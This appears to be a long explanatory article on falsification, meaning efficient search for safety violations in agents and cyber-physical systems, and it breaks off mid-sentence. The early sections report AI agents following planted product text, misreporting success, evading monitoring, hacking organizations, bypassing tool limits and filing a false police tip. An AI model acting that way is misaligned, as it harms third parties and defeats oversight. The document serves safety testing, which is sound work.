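# Searching Efficiently for Safety Violations When Each Test of an Agent Is Expensive

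## Why random testing fails when each run is costly

Falsification is the search for a test that makes a system break a stated safety rule. Engineers use it on software-controlled machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots, when the software is too complex to prove safe mathematically. People who test AI agents, meaning language models that act through tools such as web browsers and payment services, now face much the same difficulty. Their systems mostly work, the worst failures are rare, and each test is expensive.

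### The testing loop

*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 750 safety tests for agents that run everyday errands, describes a food-delivery agent that recognized a customer's allergy but still ordered a product containing the allergen, because an attacker had planted misleading text in the product's listing. The agent is the *system under test*. The rule it broke, "never order a product with an allergen the customer has named", is a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. A *run* is one complete test, from the customer's request to the finished order. The *search space* is everything the tester may vary between runs (the wording of the request, the shop's listings, the contents of the agent's memory). A *counterexample* is an input whose run violates the specification.

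Testing is then a loop. The tester chooses an input, runs the system, checks the outcome against the specification, and chooses again.

The *checker* is whatever does the checking, and it can be easy or hard to build. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A few lines of code can check that. Most of what a delivery agent might do wrong can't be reduced to a formula like this, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, judge each run against a written rule. Two people then verified each verdict and corrected fewer than 5% of them.

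The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside, only to give it inputs and observe what it does. Engineers call this *black-box testing*. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical model of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but Corso and colleagues note that it often scales badly, and that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. Black-box testing has a scaling problem too, because the tester can disturb a run at every step. With ten possible disturbances at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ different runs.

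The simplest way to choose the next input is to draw it at random. This requires no theory of where failures lie, and it supports statistical claims that more sophisticated methods do not. Its weakness is *sample efficiency*, the number of runs a method needs to find a failure.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

Suppose that each random run fails independently with probability *p*. The first failure then comes on run *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹*p*, and it takes 1/*p* runs on average. A failure with probability 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 1,000 runs on average, but the number varies widely. Half of all testers would see a failure by run 693, while 37% would still have seen none after 1,000 runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 2,995 runs.

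Now suppose that the tester has made *N* runs and all were clean. How high could the failure rate still be? The probability of *N* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, which is weak assurance for a system that will run millions of times. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The 95% describes the procedure. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time.

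How much the inefficiency of random testing matters depends on how rare the failure is, and some failures of AI agents are common. The seven agents that Zheng and colleagues tested broke their rules in 25% to 60% of tasks when under attack, so testing randomly chosen tasks would find a violation in about four runs or fewer on average. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions of programming agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in around 2%. At that rate, finding a case of either takes about fifty sessions on average. Failures this common can be found without a sophisticated search.

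But the failures that people most want to catch before release can be very rare. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organizations during security tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. The count later rose to four after a much larger scan, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

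The incidents were not spread evenly, so those numbers don't give a fixed per-run probability. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet while their instructions told them they were in a simulation without it. Nearly all runs drawn at random from the whole collection would have come from evaluations where this could not happen, so someone with a reason to look at that partner's evaluations would have needed far fewer runs. Directed search depends on this kind of clustering, because no method of choosing inputs could beat a random draw if failures were scattered without any pattern.

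### What a run costs

For agents that work through software, the most visible cost is the bill for the model's computing time. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on stopping agent tests once their outcome is predictable, reports measured costs taken in June 2026 from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs different models through one agent program. The table gives the price of having the agent attempt every task in each benchmark once, with the price per run in brackets.

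| Benchmark | Runs in a pass | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 ($1.43) | $760 ($1.52) | $935 ($1.87) |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $735 ($1.47) | $460 ($0.92) | $810 ($1.62) |
| Commit0 | 54 | $674 ($12.48) | $300 ($5.56) | $64 ($1.19) |
| GAIA | 165 | $1,305 ($7.91) | $122 ($0.74) | $297 ($1.80) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $2,270 ($4.39) | $1,453 ($2.81) | $641 ($1.24) |

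These benchmarks measure ability, not safety, but a safety test of similar length would use a similar amount of computing. At these prices, 1,000 runs cost between about $740 and $12,500. A large company can afford that, and might reasonably pay it to find a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. For a failure that occurs once in 47,000 runs, finding one counterexample to one specification costs about $587,000 on average at the top price. The cost also recurs because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a team may repeat a benchmark dozens of times in one development cycle as it changes the prompt, the surrounding program or the model. After each change, the old version's clean runs no longer bound the new version's failure rate.

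Reviewers' time can run out before the budget does. The *Risky-Bench* evaluation tested seven agents on 750 tasks, and having two people verify each of the 5,250 verdicts required 10,500 human judgments. Replacing those people with a model judge is harder when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs and the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms for every true one, and someone has to review every flagged run.

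Testing physical systems adds burdens that a price per token doesn't measure. A robot arm wears out, a crash may destroy the vehicle under test, and someone must reset the scene before each new trial. Suppose, as a modest assumption, that one robot trial takes five minutes including the reset. Then 1,000 trials occupy the robot and its attendant for 83 hours. Under the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or 250 hours. Simulation removes the danger and the wear, but it takes computing time, and the simulated machine may not behave like the real one.

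A run can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

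The best-documented case, described in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), began as a kind of random test. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for sending tips on unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled it in, indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic notified them in October.

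Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. Even so, the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026) until it can guarantee control of its agents (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026). The computing for the Philadelphia run probably cost very little. The more serious consequences were for a police department and then for every later evaluation that would have used the live web, since a test on an offline copy resembles real use less closely. More random runs on live pages would have created more chances of reaching a page like the one in the Philadelphia run.

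### What the tester wants to know

How many runs are enough depends also on the question, and testers ask at least three that call for different methods.

Random testing needs the most runs when the goal is to estimate how often the system fails. If a tester estimates the rate by counting failures in *N* random runs, the relative error is roughly 1/√(*pN*), where *p* is the true failure rate, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If the system fails once in 1,000 runs, that takes about 100,000 runs. The tester also has to draw inputs as often as they occur in real use, which requires a model of real use. Importance sampling is the usual way to reduce the number of runs. It draws inputs from a different distribution in which failures are common, then weights each failure by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Without those weights,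 the fraction of runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in real use, because a search that finds 40 failures in 100 runs may have directed all 100 toward one unusual part of the search space.

Even a careful estimate holds only for the conditions of the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-relevant decisions in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests overstated the danger. Other tests could understate it, so a bound from 3,000 test runs without a violation does not automatically apply to real use.

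A developer who wants to repair the system needs to find many different failures, not just one. Suppose the system has ten separate faults, each appearing in 1 random run in 10,000. On average, the first failure takes 1,000 runs to find, but seeing all ten faults at least once takes about 29,000, because most of the later failures are repeats. An efficient search for one failure can do badly at this task, since it is rewarded for returning to a weakness it has already found. The search needs an explicit reward for finding failures unlike the earlier ones.

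Falsification in the strict sense means finding a single failure, which is the least ambitious goal. If the checker is right, one counterexample proves that the system can break the rule and shows how. Finding none is much less conclusive, because an untried input may still fail after any finite number of clean runs. Corso and colleagues observe that complete coverage could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples. Nor can the tester apply the rule of three to a directed search, because its derivation assumes random draws. In practice, engineers do deem a system safe when "adequate" exploration finds no failures, but this is a convention. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". The convention's value depends on how reliably the same search finds failures in systems known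 to have them, and on the specification, since no search will report a harm that nobody wrote a rule against.

Unlike random testing, a directed search needs information from the runs that pass. A pass/fail checker records a thousand safe aircraft encounters identically, even though the aircraft may have cleared the limit by a few feet in some and by miles in others. The near misses are clues to where to test next. Corso and colleagues therefore start with a function that scores how safe each run was. When engineers have written the specification in a formal language, the natural score is its robustness value, the margin by which the run satisfied or violated the specification.

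## A car gearbox and the distance to breaking a rule

Researchers often try new search methods first on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The model began as a demonstration from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB and Simulink. It takes two inputs that vary over time, the throttle position (0 to 100) and the brake (0 to 325), and both can be active at once. It outputs the car's road speed, its engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) and the gear, from first to fourth.

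Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a version made of 69 blocks, including six look-up tables and two pieces of switching logic that run in parallel. Even this small model was too complex for the formal verification tools of the time, but it is quick to simulate. Their searches made 1,000 runs in about 93 seconds, so they could repeat each search a hundred times to see how reliably it worked. The number of runs a search needs on the gearbox is a guide to how long the same search would take on a slower system.

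### Turning a rule into a number

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. A run's robustness value under an STL rule is positive if the rule held and negative if the run broke it.

The smallest piece of a rule is an *atom*, a comparison such as "speed ≤ 120". The tester scores an atom by rearranging it into a quantity *h* that is at least zero when the comparison holds. Here *h* = 120 − speed, so the atom scores 30 at a speed of 90 and −5 at a speed of 125. Larger rules combine atoms, and each way of combining them has its own scoring formula. The table follows the standard definitions given in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026).

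| Rule | Robustness value at time *t* |
|---|---|
| Atom, *h* ≥ 0 | *h* at time *t* |
| not *A* | the value of *A* with its sign changed |
| *A* and *B* | the smaller of the two values |
| *A* or *B* | the larger of the two values |
| always *A*, from *a* to *b* seconds ahead | the lowest value of *A* in that window |
| eventually *A*, from *a* to *b* seconds ahead | the highest value of *A* in that window |
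| *A* until *B*, with *B* due from *a* to *b* seconds ahead | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of *B*'s value then and *A*'s lowest value up to then; keep the highest result |

"And" takes the minimum because breaking any one part breaks the whole rule. "Always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason. Engineers write many rules in the form "if *A* then *B*", which means "(not *A*) or *B*" and so takes the maximum.

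As an example of "until", suppose that car 1 must stay at or below 50 until car 2 has reached 30, and that a monitor records three moments. Car 1 goes at 40, 45 and 55, so its margins are 10, 5 and −5. Car 2 goes at 10, 25 and 35, so its margins are −20, −5 and 5. Each moment's score is the smaller of car 2's margin at that moment and car 1's lowest margin so far. The scores are −20 (the smaller of −20 and 10), −5 (of −5 and 5) and −5 (of 5 and −5). The best of these is −5, so the run broke the rule by 5. It would have just met the rule if car 2 had been 5 faster at the second moment or car 1 had been 5 slower at the third.

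### The speed rule

The best-known requirement for the gearbox, AT1, is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In STL this is "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". The atom scores 120 − speed, and "always" takes its lowest value in the window, so

robustness = lowest value of (120 − speed) = 120 − peak speed in the first 20 seconds.

Choosing a throttle setting for every instant would give the search an unlimited number of variables, so Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the throttle by seven control points and the brake by three, spaced evenly over a 50-second drive, and interpolate between them. Each candidate input is a list of ten numbers, seven between 0 and 100 and three between 0 and 325. Trying every combination of ten settings per number would take 10¹⁰ runs.

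They work through two such inputs, both with the brake off. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car's speed peaks at about 119.6 within the 20-second window, which gives a robustness value of about +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but AT1 doesn't cover that. With full throttle at all seven points, the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds. The robustness value is about −0.21, so the input is a counterexample.

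The two inputs differ in four numbers, but only the fourth throttle point should matter. If the points span the whole drive, the third throttle point falls at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. With straight lines between the points, the throttle in the near miss starts to drop about three seconds before the window ends. Raising the fourth point from 0 to 100 would remove that drop and produce the violation. A pass/fail checker would give a tester no reason to search near this drive. The value +0.42 shows that the drive is already close to a violation, and the value should fall toward zero and then below it as the fourth point rises.

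Random sampling would rarely find an input that breaks this rule. Full throttle throughout breaks it by only 0.21, so the violating inputs probably make up a small part of the search space. If, for example, a violation required each of the first three throttle points to be above 95, a uniform random draw would meet that condition once in 8,000 tries, and most of those draws would also apply the brake.

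### Searching downhill

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined robustness for rules of this kind in a University of Pennsylvania technical report in 2006, and published a version for continuous-time signals in 2009. They worked with metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL, and measured how far a recorded signal lies from one that would get the opposite verdict. Their definition guarantees that if a run scores +5, any other run whose outputs stay within 5 of the recorded outputs at every moment also obeys the rule. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs, because a small change in the throttle may change the speed by a lot.

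Abbas and colleagues built a search on this measure. Finding a counterexample becomes a minimization problem, in which the search looks for the input with the lowest robustness value and stops when the value drops below zero. Nobody can write down a formula for the value as a function of the ten numbers, let alone differentiate it, so the search has to learn from runs. Theirs is a *Monte Carlo* method, a random walk that tends to go downhill. Call the current input *x* and its robustness value *f*(*x*). The algorithm proposes a new input *x*′, runs the system on it, and computes

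α = exp(−β(*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*))).

It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and moves to *x*′ if that number is no larger than α. If *x*′ has a lower value than *x*, α is greater than 1, so the walk always moves. It sometimes moves to a higher value too. With β = 1, it accepts a step from a value of 5 to 6 with probability 37%, and from 5 to 8 with probability 5%. These uphill steps let the walk escape from a *local minimum*, an input that is better than its neighbors but still isn't a counterexample.

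A large β makes uphill steps rare, so the walk can get stuck, while a small β makes it wander. The algorithm therefore raises β if the walk is accepting more than half of its proposals and lowers β if it is accepting fewer. To make a proposal, it picks a random direction from the current input, works out how far it can go each way before any of the input's numbers leaves its allowed range, and picks a point between those limits.

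With a pass/fail checker, this method could not guide the search toward failures. Every passing run would have the same score, so α would always equal 1 and the walk would accept every proposal until it hit a failure by chance.

The experiments compared the walk with uniform random sampling. Each method made 100 separate searches per problem, each limited to 1,000 runs. Besides the gearbox, the experiments included a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit used in converting analog signals to digital. Its input range was narrowed to make violations harder to find.

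| Problem | Guided searches that succeeded | Random searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, rule 1 | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Gearbox, rule 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Gearbox, rule 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Gearbox, rules 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Modulator, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

On the third gearbox rule, random sampling found no failures in 100,000 runs, so by the rule of three its failure rate is at most about 1 in 33,000. The guided walk found 51 counterexamples in at most 100,000 runs, or at least one per 2,000 runs on average. Even if the random rate is at its upper bound, the guided walk was at least 17 times as efficient on this rule.

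Random sampling did slightly better on the easy rules because the guided walk sometimes got stuck in a local minimum. Restarting the walk occasionally would probably help, but the experiment didn't test this. Abbas and colleagues recommend random sampling early in a design, when errors are common, and guided search once the design has matured.

This comparison uses random sampling as a stand-in for pass/fail guidance. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) compared robustness values with pass/fail scores directly, using four search algorithms and three ways of scoring a run. Robustness values typically led to better results. The best combination of algorithm and score depended on both the model and the rule.

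Two MATLAB tools made the approach widely available. Abbas and colleagues put their method into S-TaLiRo, and Breach offers several other search algorithms. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python toolbox with the same structure as S-TaLiRo. The user supplies a system, a specification and an optimizer, and the toolbox combines the system and specification into one function that takes a list of numbers and returns a robustness value. The optimizer has access only to this function. It can stop at the first negative value or keep searching for the worst violation it can find within its budget.

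### Flat ground and yes/no conditions

A robustness value can guide a search only if it changes when the input changes, and on AT1 it often doesn't. With straight lines between control points, the last three throttle points and the last brake point affect the drive only after 25 seconds. Four of the ten numbers therefore don't affect the result, so a search that varies only those gets the same value every time. Engineers call such a region a *plateau*. The minimum and maximum operations also create kinks, where a different moment or a different part of the rule starts to determine the value. This is one reason most tools use search algorithms that don't need a slope.

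Yes/no conditions create larger plateaus. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses benchmark sets that include rules of the form "whenever the car is in fourth gear, its speed must exceed a set value". If that value is 35, the car breaks the rule by being in fourth gear at a speed of 35 or less. "In fourth gear" is either true or false, so it has no natural margin. Suppose the tester gives it a fixed score of +100 whenever the car is in another gear. The rule then scores at least 100 throughout any drive that never reaches fourth gear. At ordinary speeds it scores exactly 100, whether the car reached third gear or never left first. The score therefore doesn't guide the search toward fourth gear, and getting there is the hardest part of the task.

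Abbas and colleagues fixed this by counting gear changes, or more generally changes of operating mode. A car in first gear is three shifts away from fourth, and a car in third is one shift away. Their robustness value is a pair of numbers: the count of mode changes still needed and an ordinary distance. The search compares the counts first and uses the distance only to break ties. This raised the number of successful searches from 55 to 94 out of 100 on one gearbox rule that involved modes, and from 5 to 47 on a navigation problem with many modes.

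They also tried a more detailed version on the navigation problem, which also measured the distance to the condition that triggers the next mode change. It succeeded 38 times, compared with 47 for the plain count. Both versions need a map of the system's modes and the transitions between them, which a tester who sees only inputs and outputs may not have.

### When one quantity hides another

The *scale problem* affects rules that combine quantities of different sizes. Zhang and colleagues give the example "whenever the engine speed is above 4,000 rpm, the road speed must be above 20". This means "engine speed is at most 4,000, or road speed is above 20", so at each moment its robustness value is

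the larger of (4,000 − engine speed) and (road speed − 20).

Suppose the engine turns at 2,500 rpm and the car moves at 45. The terms are 1,500 and 25, and the value is 1,500. If the car slows to 21, it is much closer to breaking the second half of the rule, but the value is still 1,500. Road speed has no effect until the engine speed comes within a few dozen rpm of its limit. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would change that limit from 4,000 to 240,000 and make the problem worse, although the car and the rule would be the same.

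Rules with "and" have the same problem in reverse, because the smaller term hides the larger one. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule "road speed stays below 135 and engine speed stays below 4,780" by multiplying both the road speed and its limit by various factors. They ran 30 searches on each version with Breach and 30 with their own method.

| Road speed multiplied by | Breach: successful searches | Zhang and colleagues' method |
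|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

Breach failed in every search when the road speed was multiplied by 10, an obvious remedy that brings the two quantities to about the same size. No input could push the engine speed past 4,780, so the only way to break the rule was to drive faster than 135. At a road speed of 128 and an engine speed of 4,740, the margins in the original units are 7 and 40, so the search targets the road speed. Multiplying the road speed by 10 changes the margins to 70 and 40, so the search targets the engine speed, which can't rise enough to break the rule. Dividing the road speed by 100 worked well because it made the road speed's margin the smaller one almost everywhere. But to choose that scaling, a tester would have to know in advance which half of the rule can fail, which is what the test is meant to find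 out.

Zhang and colleagues' method treats the choice between the two halves of the rule as a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard statistics problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round it chooses one half, tries to lower that half's value, and records the proportional improvement since the start. A fall from 40 to 30 counts as 25%, whatever the units, so the method never has to compare the two margins directly. It uses more of its runs on the half that is improving faster but still tries the other occasionally.

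An "or" rule is broken only when both halves fail at the same moment, so the method needs an extra step. While working on one half, it counts only the moments when the other half has already failed. This relies on each half being fairly easy to break separately, since otherwise there would be no such moments to count. On 60 rules that nobody had rescaled, the method also succeeded more often than Breach overall and took less time. But it handles only rules with two parts.

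A later tool, ForeSee, extends the idea to rules with any number of parts. Its measure, called *QB-robustness*, is quantitative for one chosen part of the rule and Boolean (true or false) for the others. Consider the rule "the gear stays below sixth and the speed stays below 130". The gearbox has only four gears, so the first part can never fail, but its margin in fourth gear is 2. At a speed of 110 the ordinary robustness value is therefore 2, and it stays there until the speed passes 128. With the speed as the chosen part, QB-robustness checks only that the gear condition holds, so its value is 20 and falls with every increase in speed. The sign of the result always matches whether the rule was kept or broken, whichever part the tool chooses.

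ForeSee has to find which part to choose, so it arranges the parts of the rule as a tree, makes short searches along different branches, and returns more often to the branches where the value is falling. When its developers compared it with Breach on 30 rules, ForeSee found counterexamples more often on 25. It did clearly worse on a rule whose parts all had to fail together and were all hard to break, because focusing on any single part did not help and the runs spent comparing parts were wasted.

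### Scoring each moment, and scoring by hand

Even for a rule with a single part, the robustness value of "always" depends only on the worst moment of a run. Suppose the car reaches 110 after eight seconds and then slows down. The robustness value for AT1 so far is +10. It stays at +10 whether the car then drives at 40 or climbs back to 109, although the second drive is much closer to a violation. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) proposes a monitor that tracks how far the present moment is from causing a violation. In this example, that distance could be the current margin, which is 80 for the slow drive and 11 for the fast one.

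The tool CRLFal uses these scores to train a search by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the report of a yearly competition between falsification tools, describes the process. A neural network chooses the next piece of the input, the simulator produces the next stretch of the drive, and the monitor scores that stretch as a reward. Each run therefore yields many scores, which matters when runs are limited, and CRLFal had only 100 per search in the competition. A second network learns to predict the total reward that each choice will lead to. *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications …* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rewards to train controllers that obey a rule instead.

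Another tool, ATheNA, lets an engineer add a hand-written score, or *fitness function*, based on a guess about what will cause a violation. The search minimizes a weighted average of that score and the robustness value. For AT1, Khandait and colleagues report a weight of 0.4 on robustness and 0.6 on the hand-written score. That score rewards a high throttle during the first 17 seconds and a low brake during the first 25.

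Hand-written scores are most useful where the automatic value is least informative. Four of the benchmark's rules consist entirely of yes/no conditions. Each requires the car to stay in a given gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. For two of these rules, ATheNA's developers gave robustness zero weight and used only the hand-written score. The score for the first-gear rule steers the first three throttle points toward 35%, 0% and 50%, and the brake as high as possible.

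ATheNA's hand-written scores came from reverse-engineering the model, so a low run count for ATheNA doesn't include the work of studying the system beforehand. For AT1, the score nearly gives the answer, because its ideal input, full throttle with no brake, is the counterexample. An engineer with a good theory of how a system fails can save many runs this way. If the theory is wrong, the score steers the search away from the real failure, and the more heavily the score is weighted, the less the robustness value can correct it.

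## Controllers with several requirements and Bayesian optimization

The random walk on the gearbox compares each new run only with the current one and discards all earlier results, which is wasteful when a run takes an hour. *Bayesian optimization* fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the system, to all the runs so far and uses the model's predictions to choose the next input.

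Fitting the model also takes computing time, so the method is worthwhile only when each run takes a long time. Khandait and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition between falsification tools, a method of this kind spent 39% of its time simulating an F-16 and the rest on its own calculations. If each simulation had taken an hour, that overhead would hardly have mattered.

### Predicting a run that nobody has made

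The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. It treats the unknown robustness values at all possible inputs as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. Before the first run, the tester chooses a *prior*, which consists of an expected value (often zero) and a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A common kernel is

k(*x*, *x*′) = *v* exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ²),

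where *v* is the prior variance and ℓ is the *length scale*, the distance over which values stay similar. With *v* = 1 and ℓ = 1, inputs a distance of 1 apart have a correlation of 0.61. At a distance of 3 it is only 0.01.

Each run then updates the prior. Suppose the tester has made *n* runs and recorded their robustness values in a list **y**. Let **K** be the *n* × *n* table of kernel values between the inputs already tested, **k**(*x*) the list of kernel values between those inputs and a new input *x*, and σ² the variance of any noise in the results. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, give the standard formulas for a prior mean of zero:

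predicted value *m*(*x*) = **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹ **y**

variance *s*²(*x*) = k(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ (**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹ **k**(*x*).

The prediction is a weighted sum of the results so far. The variance starts at its prior level and falls as runs accumulate near *x*. It depends only on where those runs were, not on their results.

For example, a noise-free system has one input, *x*, between 0 and 3, and two runs have returned robustness values of 2 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2. At *x* = 1, halfway between them, the formula gives each result a weight of 0.534, so the prediction is 0.534 × 2 + 0.534 × 1 = 1.60, with a standard deviation of 0.59. At *x* = 3, the weights are −0.072 and 0.616, so the prediction is 0.47. The standard deviation is larger, 0.79, because only one run is nearby.

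A violation at *x* = 1 would require the true value to lie 2.7 standard deviations below the prediction, which has a probability of about 0.35%. At *x* = 3 the distance is 0.6 standard deviations and the probability is 28%, so the next run should be at *x* = 3.

### Choosing the next run

The *acquisition function* is the rule that uses the model's predictions to choose the next test. It must balance *exploitation*, testing where the predicted value is low, against *exploration*, testing where the model is uncertain. Four kinds are common. Below, *f*\* is the lowest value found so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density.

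- *Probability of improvement* is the chance that a run will fall below a target *t*, which is Φ((*t* − *m*)/*s*). The usual target is *f*\*, but for falsification *t* = 0 is the natural choice.
- *Expected improvement* also counts the size of the gain: (*f*\* − *m*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*), with *z* = (*f*\* − *m*)/*s*.
- The *lower confidence bound* is *m* − √β *s*. The search picks the input where this is lowest, and a larger β makes it explore more.
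- *Entropy search* picks the run that should teach the tester most about where the minimum lies. If *H* measures the uncertainty about that location, the score is *H* now minus the expected *H* after the run. Dividing the score by the price of the run lets a search choose among simulators of different cost.

In the example, the first three all prefer *x* = 3.

| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
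| Chance of a violation (*t* = 0) | 0.35% | 28% |
| Chance of beating the best so far (*t* = 1) | 15% | 75% |
| Expected improvement | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Lower confidence bound, √β = 2 | 0.42 | −1.11 |

If the run at *x* = 3 returns a negative value, the search is over. If it returns 0.5, the tester adds the result to **y** and recomputes the predictions. The predicted chance of a violation at *x* = 2.5 then falls from 5.6% to less than 1 in 100,000, because both neighbors are positive and the kernel rules out a sudden dip between them. This estimate has no basis if the real system changes abruptly, for example by switching gear at *x* = 2.4.

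The prior mean, which is the value assumed where no tests have been run, also matters. If the input range had extended to 4, the estimated chance of a violation there would have been 46%, and far from all the data it approaches 50%. This is only because the prior mean was set to zero, which is also the threshold between passing and failing. Some methods avoid this by estimating the mean from the runs.

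*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete search. The tester first runs the system on randomly chosen inputs and stops if one is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program fits the surrogate model to the results, finds the input with the best acquisition score, runs the system on it and adds the result to the data. It repeats these steps until it finds a negative value or exhausts the budget. Finding the best score is also an optimization problem, but each evaluation runs only the surrogate, not the system.

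### A separate model for each requirement

The kernel above assumes that robustness changes smoothly with the input. Rules with more than one part break this assumption because taking a minimum or maximum creates kinks. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) therefore models each part with its own Gaussian process and applies the minimum and maximum afterwards.

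One of the paper's examples is a quadcopter that must fly below 3 meters whenever its battery is below 30%. The rule's value is the larger of two margins, (battery − 0.3) and (3 − altitude), and is negative when the quadcopter breaks the rule. For each candidate input, the method computes a lower confidence bound for each margin and takes the larger bound. If the bounds are −0.05 for the battery and 0.4 for the altitude, the rule's bound is 0.4, and the input looks safe. If they are −0.05 and −0.2, the rule's bound is −0.05, so the input might cause a violation. The method runs the input with the lowest combined bound, then updates the models of both margins.

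This should also reduce the scale problem, because each gearbox run provides data on how the road speed responds, even while the engine-speed margin determines the rule's value. But the final comparison still mixes units, so badly scaled margins can make the search focus on the wrong part of the rule until the models become accurate.

Ghosh and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy problem, minimizing the larger of sin(*w*) + 0.65 and cos(*w*) + 0.65 for *w* between 0 and 10. The value is negative on only about 1.6% of the range, so random sampling would need 64 tries on average to find a negative value. They started with five random samples and repeated the search 15 times. With separate models of the two functions, the search found the minimum in about five further runs every time. With a single model of the combined value, it took more than 35, and in 5 of the 15 repeats it failed to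 find the minimum within 50.

They then tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with ten searches per method and 200 runs per search. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target or at least avoid needless rotation. The search varied six numbers, which set the goal position and the disturbances to the arm's position and velocity. Searches that used separate models found the most counterexamples. Random sampling found none in three of its ten searches.

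In the other task, an underpowered car had to climb a hill quickly, or else stay near its starting point and within a speed limit. The search varied five numbers, including the car's power and the goal's position. For one of the two controllers tested, a single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling, because it fitted the kinked function so badly that the search ran tests in the wrong places. Its worst counterexamples were still more severe, with the lowest value per search averaging −0.39, against −0.04 for random sampling. Separate models did better on both measures, with an average lowest value of −0.54.

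These searches continued after the first failure, so their failure counts may include many repeats of one weakness. The toy problem is better evidence about speed.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the method can certify a system. If the combined lower bound is above zero for every input, then with probability at least 1 − δ no input breaks the rule. The proof requires

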